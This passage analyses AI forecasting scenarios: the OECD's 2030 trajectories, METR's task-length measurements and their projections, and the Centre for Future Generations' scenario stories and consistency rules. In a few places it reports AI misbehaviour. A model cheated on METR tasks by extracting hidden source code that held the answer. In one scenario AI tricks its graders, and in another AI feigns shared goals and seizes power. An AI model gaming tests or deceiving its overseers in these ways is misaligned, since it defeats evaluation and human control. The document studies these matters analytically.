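| Progress Stalls | Much like those of 2025: quick at some tasks that take a person hours, but unreliable | Detailed prompts, context and review | The speed of airliners, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Useful assistants for well-scoped tasks that take a person hours or days | Clearly scoped tasks, guidance, review of important decisions | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
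| Progress Continues | Able to finish many month-long professional projects, if these are purely digital | General directions and limits | Moore's law, the doubling of chip power about every two years |
| Progress Accelerates | Equal or superior to people in most or all cognitive abilities; robots mostly still behind | Collaboration where necessary | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster |

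The parallels show that each kind of curve has occurred in some technology. They are no evidence of which one AI will follow.

Hobbs and colleagues list reasons for and against the plausibility of every scenario, but do not work out the policy implications of each. The draft had promised both. They settled on one year, although they note that the same capabilities could arrive on other dates, or that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop.

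Social factors returned only as causes. *Progress Stalls* could happen because current methods reach their limits, investors leave, the public grows cautious or governments intervene. The paper puts all of these cases in one scenario because the systems in them are equally capable. The cause still matters to a minister, since parliament can repeal a law that has stalled AI but cannot remove a technical limit. The paper also allows for a technical plateau alongside high investment, which participants in March had thought unlikely.

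GO-Science, writing four months after the OECD team, has no counterpart to *Progress Stalls*, since even *Slow Burn* assumes some further progress.

### Eight variants

The four main scenarios assume that capabilities will keep advancing at their present relative speeds, with language far ahead of robotics. Each scenario has two variants, and most of these variants change that assumption.

- *AI as a Narrow Tool* (Stalls): AI gets better at solving problems in limited areas such as coding and mathematics, but the gains do not carry over to others.
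- *Simple AI Agents* (Stalls): AI checks its own progress better, and so performs simple computer tasks for its users with acceptable reliability.
- *Simple Robots* (Slows): robots carry out tasks with several steps despite clutter, distractions and changing light.
- *Socially-Limited AI* (Slows): AI improves at analysing social situations in writing, but has trouble with groups, with remembering people and with keeping a consistent persona.
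- *Forgetful AI* (Continues): AI is creative and good at tasks with several steps, but tends to fail when it must durably learn something that was not in its training data.
- *Digital-Only AI* (Continues): AI is very capable on a computer and of little use anywhere else.
- *Artificial General Intelligence* (Accelerates): robots catch up too, and AI is at least equal to people in all nine abilities.
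- *Superintelligence* (Accelerates): AI goes on to exceed the most capable people at most or all tasks.

The first six variants address the complaint about a single line, and they closely resemble the "mediocre futures" proposed in 2024. Comparing *Progress Continues* with *Forgetful AI* shows that weak memory also makes otherwise strong systems worse at social interaction and at problems that depend on context. The last two variants only extend the line upwards.

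*Forgetful AI* also addresses the dispute about continual learning. In *Progress Continues*, developers manage without true continual learning by combining databases of key facts, the ability to consider very long texts at once, and regular automatic retraining, which is close to what the critics in March had predicted. In the *Forgetful AI* variant, this substitute fails. The set therefore keeps continual learning as an open question. It also adds agency, the critics' preferred theme, through an indicator for how well AI monitors and corrects its own reasoning.

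Each variant belongs to only one scenario, so the set includes no forgetful AI in a world of slow progress and no simple robots in a world where AI has stalled. The variants also change only the technology. Even *Socially-Limited AI* is about the social skills of AI systems, not limits that society sets on them.

### Nine interviews

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine technical experts, chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. Five work in Europe, two in North America, one in Chile and one in Japan. The best known are Russell and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. In shortened form, these were the questions:

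1. What are you most uncertain about when you think of the best AI systems of 2030?
2. What is the highest performance you expect AI to achieve reliably by then, capability by capability?
3. How much human interaction will that take?
4. What will the best systems still be unable to do reliably?
5. How capable will the most general single system, or network of systems, be?
6. What evidence supports or contradicts your expectations?
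7. Will different capabilities improve together or at different rates, and why?
8. When, if ever, will AI with little or no human input exceed people at most of these capabilities?

Most of these questions ask for forecasts. The performance the experts expected for 2030 matched *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues*. The paper avoids stating how likely its scenarios are, but this result comes close to doing so. All nine experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions. Some considered the capabilities of *Progress Accelerates* or even superintelligence possible by 2030. Others doubted that AI would match people within decades, and some could imagine progress halting completely.

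The experts largely agreed that AI would improve fastest at mathematics, programming and other well-defined tasks with plenty of good data, and at work that AI agents do on computers. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity and long-term planning. They disagreed mainly about whether current methods can overcome these weaknesses. Some thought that more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and longer tasks would produce creativity, while others believed that the design of current systems rules it out. Some expected models that combine images, text and sensor data to grasp cause and effect in the physical world, while others thought this would take a new kind of system. They also disagreed about whether skill at short, exam-style problems would extend to long plans in changing surroundings.

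The paper attributes these views to "some" and "others" without giving numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the split was eight to one or five to four. In November 2024 a member of the expert group had suggested handling disagreement by publishing the distribution of answers, which would have been easy with nine people.

The interviewees were well chosen for questions about capability, although none of them is listed as working for an AI company. The checks on the scenarios were not very independent. The expert group reviewed them, and Russell, who co-chairs the group, was also an interviewee. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers advised the OECD team. The OECD says on its web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that the paper contributed to the 2026 edition of that report. If the two publications agree about the range of plausible futures,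 their agreement only weakly confirms either one.

### Narrow systems and well-scoped tasks

In the paper, *narrow* describes an AI system that is good at few kinds of task, while *well-scoped* describes a task given to a system. Hobbs and colleagues blur this difference when they give "a specific narrow question" as an example of a clearly scoped task.

They never define "well-scoped", but their list of the tasks that most tests of AI leave out implies that a well-scoped task has a stated goal and limits, an agreed test of success, and terms that are settled before work starts. The list includes ambiguous tasks, which have an unclear scope and a great many possible solutions; tasks that are hard to verify, such as teaching a student or designing a building; and interactive tasks, which change along the way.

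The list also includes long tasks, but a task's length is separate from whether it is well-scoped. Copying 10,000 paper records into a database takes weeks but is well-scoped, unlike comforting a friend, which may take five minutes.

A system of either kind can receive a task of either kind:

| | Well-scoped task | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | A theorem prover receives an exact statement to prove, and a program checks every step. | A tool for designing materials receives a request for "a better battery", and the engineers change their minds about cost and weight as results come in. |
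| **General system** | An office assistant matches 200 invoices to bank payments and lists every discrepancy. The next day it books a train that arrives before noon and costs less than £60. | An AI system receives the job of making a town library more useful to teenagers. It has to find out what they want, try things and decide what counts as success. |

The examples for *AI as a Narrow Tool* include theorem provers and design tools. In this variant, AI cannot link tasks together to reach a larger objective, so engineers who want a better battery would have to break that goal into a series of exact questions. The title is slightly misleading, because the general systems of 2025 still exist and only the new gains are narrow.

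People define less of the AI's work with each step from *Progress Slows* through *Progress Continues* to *Progress Accelerates*. The office assistant belongs to *Progress Slows*. It can do many kinds of work, but it needs someone to define each task. In *Progress Continues*, people set an objective and some limits, and AI works out the rest. The library project would suit *Progress Accelerates*, where AI works towards broad goals and revises them when circumstances change.

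Almost every office has some well-scoped work, so a ministry that takes "well-scoped" to mean "narrow" will wrongly expect AI in *Progress Slows* to affect only a few specialised occupations. But a system that can do the well-scoped parts of many jobs can't necessarily do the whole of those jobs. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 test with tasks from 44 occupations, from industrial engineering to nursing, in which expert graders rated the best system's work as equal to or better than a human's 47.6% of the time. The test covered only precisely specified digital tasks and left out any that involved talking to other people or relied heavily on tacit knowledge, though nurses do many tasks of both kinds.

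## How the OECD set was tied to numbers

Hobbs and colleagues used judgement to score their scenarios on the indicators. The task lengths are projections from measurements, so later measurements can contradict them, and some had done so by the end of 2026.

### Nine abilities, five levels

The scores use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed and the OECD published in beta in mid-2025. Each of the nine indicators covers one human ability and has five levels, with level 5 equivalent to human performance. The OECD rated the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every indicator, and *Progress Stalls* keeps those ratings for 2030.

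| Ability | What it covers | Late 2024 and Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing speech and text | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them, also in groups | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps to analyse, predict or explain | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | Producing valuable, new and surprising work, and judging its merit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
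| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving information | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting varied scenes in varied conditions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in a natural environment | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
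| **Total** | | 22 | 26 | 33 | 43 |

*Progress Stalls* describes systems that resemble the best of 2025, but its baseline scores are the ratings for late 2024. Either no advance in 2025 was large enough to change a level, or the scores leave out a year of progress.

Scoring in whole levels also loses detail. In *Progress Slows*, five of the nine abilities improve by less than one level, so their scores do not change. *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues* have the same score for social interaction, although AI can only manage simple exchanges with several people in the first and maintains lasting relationships with them in the second.

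### Which scenarios differ in substance

Adding up the differences in level gives a rough distance between scenarios, which Hobbs and colleagues do not calculate. The distance is 4 levels between *Progress Stalls* and *Progress Slows*, 7 between *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues*, and 10 between *Progress Continues* and *Progress Accelerates*. The variants are much closer to the scenarios they modify.

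| Variant | Main scenario | Scores that change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | Problem solving +1 | 1 |
| Simple AI Agents | Stalls | Metacognition +1 | 1 |
| Simple Robots | Slows | Manipulation +1, robotic intelligence +1 | 2 |
| Socially-Limited AI | Slows | Social interaction −1 | 1 |
| Forgetful AI | Continues | Social interaction −1, problem solving −1, knowledge −1 | 3 |
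| Digital-Only AI | Continues | Vision −1, manipulation −1, robotic intelligence −1 | 3 |
| Artificial General Intelligence | Accelerates | Manipulation +1, robotic intelligence +1 | 2 |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | The same two +1, the other seven above 5 | More than 2 |

By this count, the four main scenarios differ substantially, while three of the variants are only one level away from their main scenario. *Digital-Only AI* is a borderline case because it is 3 levels from *Progress Continues*, the scenario it belongs to, and 4 from *Progress Slows*. *Superintelligence* has no exact distance because the scale ends at human performance.

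These sums are only a rough guide because the levels are ordinal. They rank systems without showing how far apart they are, just as second place in a race doesn't show how far the runner-up finished behind the winner. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each extra point always means the same improvement.

If moving from level 2 to level 3 were worth three times as much as any other step, the distances between the main scenarios would be 10, 11 and 10 instead of 4, 7 and 10, and the pattern of widening gaps would disappear. The sum also gives every ability the same weight. Manipulation and robotic intelligence have identical scores in every scenario and variant, so the sum in effect counts robotics twice.

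Some comparisons hold whatever the weights, even if the steps are unequal. For example, *Progress Slows* includes the gain in problem solving from *AI as a Narrow Tool* and adds gains in three other abilities, so it must be further from *Progress Stalls*.

A short distance between scenarios can still matter a great deal to a ministry. One extra level of metacognition separates the systems in *Simple AI Agents*, which can carry out simple computer tasks without supervision, from those in *Progress Stalls*. An employment ministry might care more about that one level than about the two levels that separate *Progress Accelerates* from *Artificial General Intelligence*.

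### How METR measures task length

The projections rely on work by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced task length as a measure of AI ability.

METR explains the procedure on the web page that gives its current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The task length is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

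The chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% task length and *b* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, *h* was 137 minutes, and Hobbs and colleagues report an 80% task length of 26 minutes. From these two figures, *b* is about 0.83, which gives GPT-5 a roughly one in four chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours.

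Task length measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each one can be very different. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. METR also requires a task to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

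Hobbs and colleagues write that GPT-5 manages tasks of 217 minutes at 50% success, but their table of measurements gives 137 minutes as the longest software task length observed. METR's figure for GPT-5 is around 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so somebody probably read "2h17" as 217. Starting from 217 minutes would bring each date in the steady projection forward by nearly five months.

### The arithmetic of the projections

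According to METR's 2025 paper, the task length of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Hobbs and colleagues changed that rate to suit each scenario:

- *Progress Stalls* allows one more doubling and then stops, at 274 minutes, or 4 hours and 34 minutes. The paper prints this as 4 hours.
- *Progress Slows* makes each doubling take 30% longer than the one before.
- *Progress Continues* keeps the doubling time at seven months.
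- *Progress Accelerates* makes each doubling take 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes time *T* and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, the doublings take *T*, *Tr*, *Tr*² and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is *T*(*r*^*n* − 1)/(*r* − 1), or *nT* if *r* is 1. With *T* = 7 months, the results are as follows.

| Doublings | Task length in hours | Slows (*r* = 1.3) | Continues (*r* = 1) | Accelerates (*r* = 0.9) |
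|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 9.1 | 16 months | 14 months | 13 months |
| 4 | 37 | 43 months | 28 months | 24 months |
| 6 | 146 | 89 months | 42 months | 33 months |
| 8 | 585 | 167 months | 56 months | 40 months |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so eight doublings at a steady rate reach 585 hours in April 2030. That is about 24 days of 24 hours each, which agrees with the paper's figure of 24 days for *Progress Continues* in mid-2030.

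In *Progress Accelerates*, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total time never exceeds 7/0.1 = 70 months. An unlimited number of doublings fits into that period, so the projected task length becomes infinite in June 2031. This follows from the formula and is not evidence about AI. If each doubling were faster than the last by a different constant percentage, the projected task length would still become infinite, but on a different date.

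Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show how other rates would change the scenario's arrival date. It would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each were 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration. They do not name the task length that counts as arrival, but about twenty doublings would reproduce all three dates. Starting from 137 minutes, twenty doublings give a task that would take roughly 1,200 years of full-time work. Since they also believe task length stops being a useful measure beyond one month, these dates deserve little weight.

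The choice of a seven-month doubling time matters even more than the choice of 10%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which the OECD team used for its measurements, noted that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. With a steady doubling time of four months, AI would reach the 585-hour mark in April 2028, eight months earlier than in *Progress Accelerates*, which starts with a doubling time of seven months.

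The team made the same projections for six other kinds of task, with very different results. Self-driving cars could go 93 minutes without human intervention, and that time doubled every 20 months. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, the time started at only 1.8 minutes but doubled every four months. METR warns that many of these benchmarks have less robust data than its software tasks. The printed results for science questions also contain an error, giving "1 month" in *Progress Continues* but more than a month in the slower scenario.

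### Calendar months and working months

The paper's longest task length is one month, defined as 43,830 minutes. That is 730.5 hours, or a twelfth of a calendar year, including nights and weekends, but METR's measurements count the hours people spend working. A full-time working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year, so the paper's month contains more than four working months.

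Days have the same problem. A reader will probably take the "24 days" in *Progress Continues* as eight-hour working days, which would total 192 hours, but the projection is 585 hours. The paper's "2 days" for *Progress Slows* stands for about 58 hours, or more than seven working days.

The dates at which AI can do a month's work therefore depend on the kind of month.

| Scenario | Task length of a working month | Task length of a calendar month | Difference |
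|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | July 2033 | December 2040 | More than 7 years |
| Continues | March 2029 | June 2030 | 15 months |
| Accelerates | May 2028 | January 2029 | 7 months |

*Progress Continues* describes AI that completes month-long professional projects in 2030. By its own projection, AI would reach this point more than a year earlier if a "month" is counted in working hours, as is usual at work.

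Requiring higher reliability lowers the estimate. GPT-5's task length at 80% success is 26 minutes, and eight doublings raise that to only 111 hours, about two-thirds of a working month. That figure is more useful for planning when the job must be done properly four times out of five.

### What METR measured next

AI passed the ceiling of the *Progress Stalls* scenario before the OECD published it in February 2026. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its results in December 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts that model's task length at about five hours.

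The next version, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours in February 2026. GO-Science cites that figure in its 2026 scenarios and compares it with about 4 minutes in March 2024, which implies a doubling roughly every three months. It adds that the benchmark covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not show that AI can work alone for that long in other fields.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test and because METR more often has to guess how long people need for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had already acknowledged that even its enlarged task set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent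 acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Even the lower end of the interval is above the OECD ceiling of 4 hours and 34 minutes, but METR had changed how it measured task length in the meantime. It enlarged the set of tasks in January and corrected a statistical mistake in March. In April Lee gave GPT-5's task length as three hours, not 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the OECD team had started from three hours, its ceiling would have been six hours, above the lower end of the interval. The February result was therefore strong but not conclusive evidence against the ceiling.

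*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. The new test includes much longer tasks, which were needed because METR had warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. A rise from 137 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours fifteen months later is 4.1 doublings, which also gives about 3.6 months each.

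Forty hours is almost nine times the ceiling of *Progress Stalls*. The other projections for November 2026 are between 8 and 9 hours in *Progress Slows*, 10 in *Progress Continues* and 11 in *Progress Accelerates*. Even *Progress Accelerates* would not have reached 40 hours until August 2027.

People closer to the data also went wrong by extrapolating. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too low.

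For software, the measurements refute both the numerical version of *Progress Stalls* and its claim that the best systems would hardly change after 2025. They do not show that rapid progress will last until 2030. If progress stopped now, AI would stay at about two-thirds of the 58 hours that *Progress Slows* projects for 2030, and a plateau at that level would be a different scenario from the paper's *Progress Stalls*.

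METR's software tasks do not test most of the wider description of *Progress Stalls*, including its assumptions that AI cannot follow a conversation among several people, learns little after its release and controls robots well only in simple surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues point out that their task categories do not correspond to the nine indicators, so nobody can convert 40 hours into a level. To find out whether the other abilities have changed, the OECD would have to rate the systems of 2026 on the same nine scales. Until then, a ministry can still use *Progress Stalls* to think about care homes or building sites, but not about software firms.

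### What task length misses

METR designs its tasks to be well-scoped, so that a program can score the results. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The people it times, like new employees, don't know the project, so an experienced member of staff might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

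The November update included some work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside an AI company are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. By those figures, the 50% task length is still below the ceiling of *Progress Stalls*, but the two measures are not equivalent because OpenAI's tasks come from real research and METR's from a test. The success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had also doubled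 from 23% in March, which suggests rapid progress. Success rates varied greatly with the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one.

Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. He calculates that, at 80% success, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He cites an estimate that the difference between experts and METR's workers, who are less familiar with the work, could explain up to a factor of ten. That would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

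Naam concedes that the chart may be right about the benchmark. His evidence is a good reason not to treat the OECD's task lengths as lengths of office work. It also casts doubt on the assumption that the two lengths grow at the same rate, because he finds that the 80% task length inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

The research organisation Epoch AI found similar results when it tested models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that led Epoch's general capability index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

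Cheating makes the measurements even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The same runs could produce very different task lengths, depending on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

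## The Centre for Future Generations set and the checking of internal consistency

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios for policymakers in July 2025. Unlike the OECD set, which describes what AI can do in 2030 but little of what happens before then, these are stories that start in mid-2025 and advance a few months at a time. Each has two endings. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) arrange the five by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. They concede that these two axes are "not precisely defined" and use them only to orient readers. The scenarios themselves are based on nine factors.

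### Five stories, ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* lists four assumptions at the start of each scenario. The story then follows a single path until an event splits it.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Where it splits | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out; agents fail at long tasks; firms adopt AI slowly; investors lose interest | Mid-2027, with the leading company's last giant training run | *A bright winter*: the run disappoints, funding collapses, cheap AI still spreads | *Decentralised mayhem*: the run succeeds, an open-weight rival catches up, hackers remove its safeguards |
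| Big AI | Agents are capable but need supervision; computing power decides who leads; open models face restrictions; a few American firms dominate | Early 2027, when the US restricts powerful open-weight models | *The agent economy*: Europe builds a competitive model of its own | *Silicon blackmail*: the US rule also binds other countries, and Europe stays dependent on American firms |
| Diplomacy | AI speeds up its own improvement; methods of control lag behind; an incident brings states together; the public demands action | Early 2029, as researchers look for ways to control AI | *Licensed utopia*: they succeed, and a treaty licenses a few companies | *Unstable pause*: they fall behind, and the US and China loosen their limits in 2031 |
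| Arms race | The US and China treat AI as a military asset; China races to catch up; nobody can verify rival projects; chips become a weapon | Mid-2028, after the US refuses a pause in military AI | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan | *Multipolar world*: China blockades Taiwan, and a nuclear standoff ends in a monitored truce |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development; giant data centres pay off; governments back national champions; speed comes before safety | Early 2030, when AI runs whole organisations | *The cognitive revolution*: AI mostly serves people, who grow rich and lose influence | *Loss of control*: AI has only pretended to share human goals, and seizes power |

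When a scenario has only one ending, readers can't tell how far earlier events had already determined it. The first draft of *Arms race* ended only in conflict, which would have suggested that state-run AI projects lead to war. In the published version, the same rivalry, theft of an American model and failed offer of a pause can also end in a truce. A diplomat who reads both endings will want to know what could sway the decision about Taiwan in 2028.

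*Take-off* has a good and a bad ending, and which one happens depends on whether the most advanced AI really shares human goals, which nobody in the story can check. The two endings have the same history until 2030, including the same warnings. In 2027 a small team at the leading company suspects that its models only appear loyal, but executives dismiss the concern. A rival company urges the government to slow AI development, without success, and a whistleblower goes public. Because these warnings come before both endings, a government could not use them to tell which one lies ahead. It would need tests that can expose hidden goals. In *Plateau*, the outcome depends on the result of one company's experiment. European governments cannot control that result, but they can strengthen the computer systems of town halls and small firms in case it is bad.

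A second ending also adds another place where a story can be inconsistent. *Plateau* assumes that extra computing power hits "a hard ceiling" and that reliable autonomous agents remain out of reach, but its ending *Decentralised mayhem* begins with a huge training run that produces an agent able to work reliably for long periods. That future may be worth preparing for, but it contradicts the scenario's assumptions.

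The numbers in *Take-off* have a similar problem. In the story, the computing power used for training grows more than fivefold a year, and AI systems exceed 10²⁹ operations by the summer of 2028. The projections published with the set start from growth of 3.5 times a year, which then slows. The largest training run of 2024 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Even without the slowdown, four years of growth at 3.5 times a year would bring that to only about 7 × 10²⁸, whereas fivefold growth would bring it to 2.9 × 10²⁹.

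### From 25 factors to ten stories

The Centre for Future Generations began in August 2024 with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, although its published lists contain only 22. It set aside those that mainly cause the others, such as a global recession, and those that mainly result from them, such as job losses. Nine remained, each phrased so that the answer is yes or no:

- AI agents reliably carry out routine office tasks of more than five steps.
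- AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster.
- Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills more than a million people.
- A known method keeps AI loyal to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work ("scalable alignment").
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
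- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations.
- The US and China have both launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to outpace each other.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on the most powerful AI.

Several of these thresholds are clear enough for an outsider to check in 2030, which is harder with a British score of 3 out of 5.

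Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Like the British team, the Centre removed some of these by morphological analysis, but it also published its four rules, none of which is sound as printed.

One rule excludes worlds that have neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment, on the grounds that alignment matters less while AI stays weak. That justifies ignoring the alignment factor in such worlds, but it doesn't justify excluding them. Taken literally, the rule would exclude the published *Plateau* scenario, in which AI never automates its own research and keeps learning to trick the programs that grade it.

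The Centre wanted another rule to exclude worlds where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, since worlds with misuse matter more to policymakers. But the pair it lists for exclusion is open models with inadequate safeguards, which is the case it meant to keep.

The third rule excludes futures with no international agreement in which one developer has a clear lead while the American lead over China is narrow. The Centre defines a narrow lead as *less than* a year, but describes it as *at least* a year when explaining the rule. If a narrow lead is at least a year, it is consistent with one developer having a clear lead, so there is no contradiction to exclude. If it is less than a year, the rule mostly works, but it also excludes any future in which a Chinese company is more than a year ahead of everyone.

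The Centre rules out scenarios in which an arms race occurs without automated AI research, arguing that governments would not otherwise give AI such priority. Yet in its own *Arms race* story, the American president starts a secret national project in 2026 because AI has become good at finding software flaws. The factors are yes-or-no and have no dates, so the rule cannot distinguish a race that starts before AI research is automated from one in which it is never automated.

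The four rules leave 210 combinations when applied as printed, and correcting the pair about open models doesn't change that number. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, asking each time whether a change in one factor would matter to a policymaker. Most of the narrowing therefore depended on discussion within the team, just as the final choice in the British exercise depended on a vote and the team's preferences.

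The Centre also consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and deliberately left out people who worked in the industry. The experts included Jeff Alstott of RAND, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who were writing their own scenario of very fast progress. Three of the 20 were senior fellows at the Centre. Hobbs and Docherty, who later led the OECD paper, also contributed, so any resemblance between the Centre's scenarios and the OECD's is weak evidence for either set.

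The experts received a first draft in September 2024, discussed it in structured sessions that November, and sent further comments until April 2025. The Centre took elements from the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their answers. However, the process the Centre describes used written comments and open discussions of drafts rather than anonymous rounds. In response to feedback, the team added the second ending of *Arms race* and more material on how AI would affect major economies. After Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, the team also rewrote an ending of *Take-off* to spread AI development across more countries.

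The Centre has since used the set to test policies. Its grant report of July 2026 says that the team tested more than forty options against all five scenarios. *AI Preparedness*, which the Centre published that April, presents the twenty that did well in each. This is a sensible way to use scenarios that have no probabilities attached, but it shows only that the options do well in the futures the team chose to write. The same limit applies to the press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, which points out that large changes lie ahead in every scenario. The Centre has a better argument that doesn't depend on the scenarios, which is that existing AI could already change work a great deal.

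### Scoring how strongly outcomes push each other

A yes-or-no check of pairs treats all the pairs that pass alike. If rivalry makes a treaty very unlikely and slow progress makes one slightly unlikely, both pairs pass because neither is impossible. A combination may also be implausible even though each pair in it looks acceptable, because several slightly unlikely pairs can together make the whole very unlikely.

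*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a method that keeps this information. Experts score how strongly each outcome of one factor promotes or hinders each outcome of another, usually from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, the analyst takes each possible outcome of every factor and adds up the scores for how the scenario's outcomes affect it. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no alternative has a higher total than the outcome in the scenario.

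Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five people who may each agree with a statement, reject it or not care. Of the 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of opinions, only two are consistent. In both, two members, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion although neither influences the other directly, because the influence passes through the rest of the group. A check of pairs would not detect this connection.

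The AI example below uses three factors from the Centre's list: whether AI automates AI research, whether rivalry between the US and China escalates, and whether states sign a binding safety agreement. The scores are invented. Each row shows how strongly one outcome supports the outcome in each column heading, and the opposite outcomes get the same score with the sign reversed.

| If this is so | Research automated | Rivalry escalates | Agreement signed |
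|---|---|---|---|
| Research automated | – | +2 | +1 |
| Research not automated | – | −1 | −1 |
| Rivalry escalates | +2 | – | −3 |
| Rivalry contained | −1 | – | +2 |
| Agreement signed | −2 | −2 | – |
| No agreement | +1 | +1 | – |

A scenario might combine automated research, escalating rivalry and no agreement. Automated research scores +2 from the rivalry and +1 from the lack of an agreement, for a total of +3. Rivalry also scores 2 + 1 = +3. A signed agreement would score 1 − 3 = −2, so "no agreement" scores +2. Each outcome scores higher than its opposite, so the scenario is consistent.

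Because the scores mirror each other, an outcome holds whenever its total is zero or more. These are the totals for all eight combinations:

| Research | Rivalry | Agreement | Totals for these outcomes | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Escalates | Signed | 0, 0, −2 | No |
| Automated | Escalates | None | +3, +3, +2 | **Yes** |
| Automated | Contained | Signed | −3, 0, +3 | No |
| Automated | Contained | None | 0, −3, −3 | No |
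| Not automated | Escalates | Signed | 0, −3, −4 | No |
| Not automated | Escalates | None | −3, 0, +4 | No |
| Not automated | Contained | Signed | +3, +3, +1 | **Yes** |
| Not automated | Contained | None | 0, 0, −1 | No |

Two worlds remain, an arms race and a calm world with a treaty. A yes-or-no check that ruled out only the least compatible pair, escalating rivalry with a signed agreement, would have left six.

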